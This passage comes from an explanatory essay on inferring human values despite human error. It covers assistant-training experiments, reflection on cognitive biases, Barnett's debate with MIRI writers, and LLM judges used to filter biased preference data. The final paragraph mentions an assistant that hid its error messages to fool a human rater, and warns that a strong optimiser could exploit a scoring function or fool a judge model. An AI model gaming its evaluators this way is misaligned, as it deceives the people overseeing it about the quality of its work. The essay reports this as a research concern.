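| Nearly optimal, with Boltzmann-like noise | 12.23 | 99% |
| Plans ahead for the best result | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates them and also plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The Boltzmann-like model predicted people's actions least accurately and built far better than people do. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant with the model that both imitated and planned. With the assistant's help, real players needed significantly fewer moves than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often inferred the mistake and removed the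 rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from corrections at a realistic scale. It's weaker evidence about values, because the experimenters gave every player a transparent blueprint of the house, and people have nothing like that when they choose a career. The blueprint meant that the experimenters knew the goal behind each recorded move when they trained the simulated humans, just as Shah and colleagues' first algorithm was given some of the rewards.

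### Judgement after reflection

If people's first answers are unreliable, a machine could aim for the answers they would give on reflection, as Steinhardt and Evans suggested. Horter and colleagues take roughly this approach, treating deliberate judgement as the true preference and hasty judgement as a distortion of it.

One of their examples is the Linda problem, an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Reflection works well here because nearly everyone accepts the relevant rule once they see that it applies.

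Bob has no such rule. A week with a lung specialist might lead him to different views than a week with old friends who smoke, so whoever chooses how he reflects is making another normative assumption.

The assumption could be short, though. "Tell him whatever he wants to know and let him think for as long as he likes" is one sentence, and it would yield a verdict on any question Bob could understand. If those verdicts were right, it would be the short theory of human error that Armstrong and Mindermann doubt anyone will find. But it would be hard to carry out, because the wording of an answer can affect Bob's verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues mention the well-known finding that people choose differently when they hear of a 90 percent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 percent death rate. Whoever answers Bob's questions has to pick one wording, and a machine that answers thousands of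 questions could lead him to almost any conclusion without lying.

Bob could choose the procedure himself, but a man in denial may well choose the week with his friends. Asking him to reflect first only raises the same problem one step earlier. This would not matter if every sensible way of reflecting led to the same answer, as it presumably does with Linda. But the experimenters' arguments about the Allais gambles persuaded only some people. And if Ghafouri and colleagues are right that people often have no view until someone asks, reflection will sometimes create a preference that didn't exist before.

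Reinterpreting people's choices also risks overriding them for their own good. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That limit is reasonable for the Linda problem, but it offers less protection to a woman who buys a doughnut, because psychologists have also run many experiments on temptation.

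### What language models have learned from people's verdicts

Nobody has written a complete account of human error, but people have recorded a vast number of judgements about particular errors in memoirs, advice columns and written arguments. A program trained to predict human text has to learn to predict these judgements too. Given a description of Anna's drive that includes the real journey times and the fact that she is in a hurry, a current language model will output that she is on the wrong road. A machine may therefore be able to learn the information that behaviour leaves out, even if nobody specifies it.

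Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, began a debate about a similar claim in 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He was responding to writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of Yudkowsky's essays describes a man who wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish by throwing her out of it. The moral is that a wish would have to include everything the man cares about. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then the leading language model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Because it could give these judgments openly, in answer to questions, he argued that a designer could use its answers as a function that scores outcomes.

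According to Barnett, the MIRI writers would answer that they never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. He agreed that this problem remained, but maintained that they had also expected it to be hard to write down a function that matched ordinary human judgement, which now looked easier than they had thought.

That second problem is the one that matters for IRL, and Barnett's argument is a serious reply to the claim that IRL only relocates the difficulty. The argument is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the designer still adds the normative assumption that whatever people would generally call a mistake is one. But that assumption can be stated in one line, and the learned model supplies the detail. Arbital, an online reference work that Barnett quotes, had already suggested that a program that works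 out human values from all the available evidence might be much shorter than a description of the values themselves, though it added that as of 2017 every formal proposal for such a program had quickly failed.

Horter and colleagues have since tested how well language models recognise mistakes. They gave models questions like the Linda problem, each with a correct answer and an answer that a particular bias would produce, and asked which answer was more biased. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking was right 98 percent of the time on a set covering 8 biases. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was right 82 percent of the time on a larger set covering 29 biases.

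They then used these verdicts to train another model on bad data, in which simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Each comparison i received its own β:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D_i)}}$$

Here D_i is the judge's estimate of the chance that the rater's choice was biased, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D_i passes θ. Comparisons that look biased therefore count for less. On the larger set, the model gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training, 1.7 percent after ordinary training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6 percent after training with the adjustable β.

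The gains depended almost entirely on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but hardly changed for the four where it did little better than chance.

The smaller judge also needed some help from people. For some biases, it could tell the two kinds of answer apart but tended to pick the correct one as biased. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify the biases where this happened, and reversed the judge's verdicts for those. This confusion is a mild form of the ambiguity between a person's values and their exact opposites, and a few labels were enough to remove it.

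### Agreeing with people and improving on them

Barnett's standard was a function "about as good as humans". That would be enough for many purposes, and it would have saved the mother in Yudkowsky's story. But IRL's most ambitious aim was to serve people better than they serve themselves, and a program that reproduces people's judgements will reproduce the mistaken ones too, just as a perfect imitator of Anna drives no better than she does.

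A language model trained on everything written before psychologists described anchoring would have had very little training text that called the effect a mistake. If asked about a shopper who paid more for a keyboard after thinking of a large number, it might well have attributed the higher payment to her wanting the keyboard. A model trained today labels this a bias because researchers ran the experiments and wrote about them. Biases that psychologists have yet to discover are missing from its training data in the same way.

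A machine might still judge better than the people it learned from. People accept many principles that they apply badly, and a program could apply them more consistently. The rules of probability were published long before the Linda problem, so a program that reasoned from them could have found the error without having read about it. Horter and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Mistral-7B's basic version answered only 42 percent of the questions correctly, but a version trained to follow instructions could usually pick out the biased answer when shown both answers, once its reversed verdicts had been corrected. Spotting a mistake seems easier than avoiding it, for these models as for people, which leaves room for improvement. Many ordinary mistakes also come from not knowing facts that somebody else has written down. If one of Anna's neighbours has timed both roads and posted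 the results, a machine can correct her without any theory of how she thinks.

These methods work when the person would accept the relevant principle or fact. They give less guidance when accepted principles conflict, as in the Allais gambles, or when the right answer differs from person to person. Most people who write about smoking call it a mistake, so a language model that follows the majority view will tend to label Bob's smoking a mistake too. That may be right for most smokers, but finding out whether it is right for Bob would require going back to what he says and does, and judging how reliable that evidence is.

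Some of Barnett's critics also worried about strong optimisation. A scoring function that matches people's judgements of ordinary outcomes may be badly wrong about strange ones, which a capable machine would seek out if they scored well. The assistant that hid its error messages fooled a human rater in this way, and it could also fool a language model judging from the same log. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the assistant has done what the user wanted. Although the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge, they argue that it would gain little by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would know the real task.
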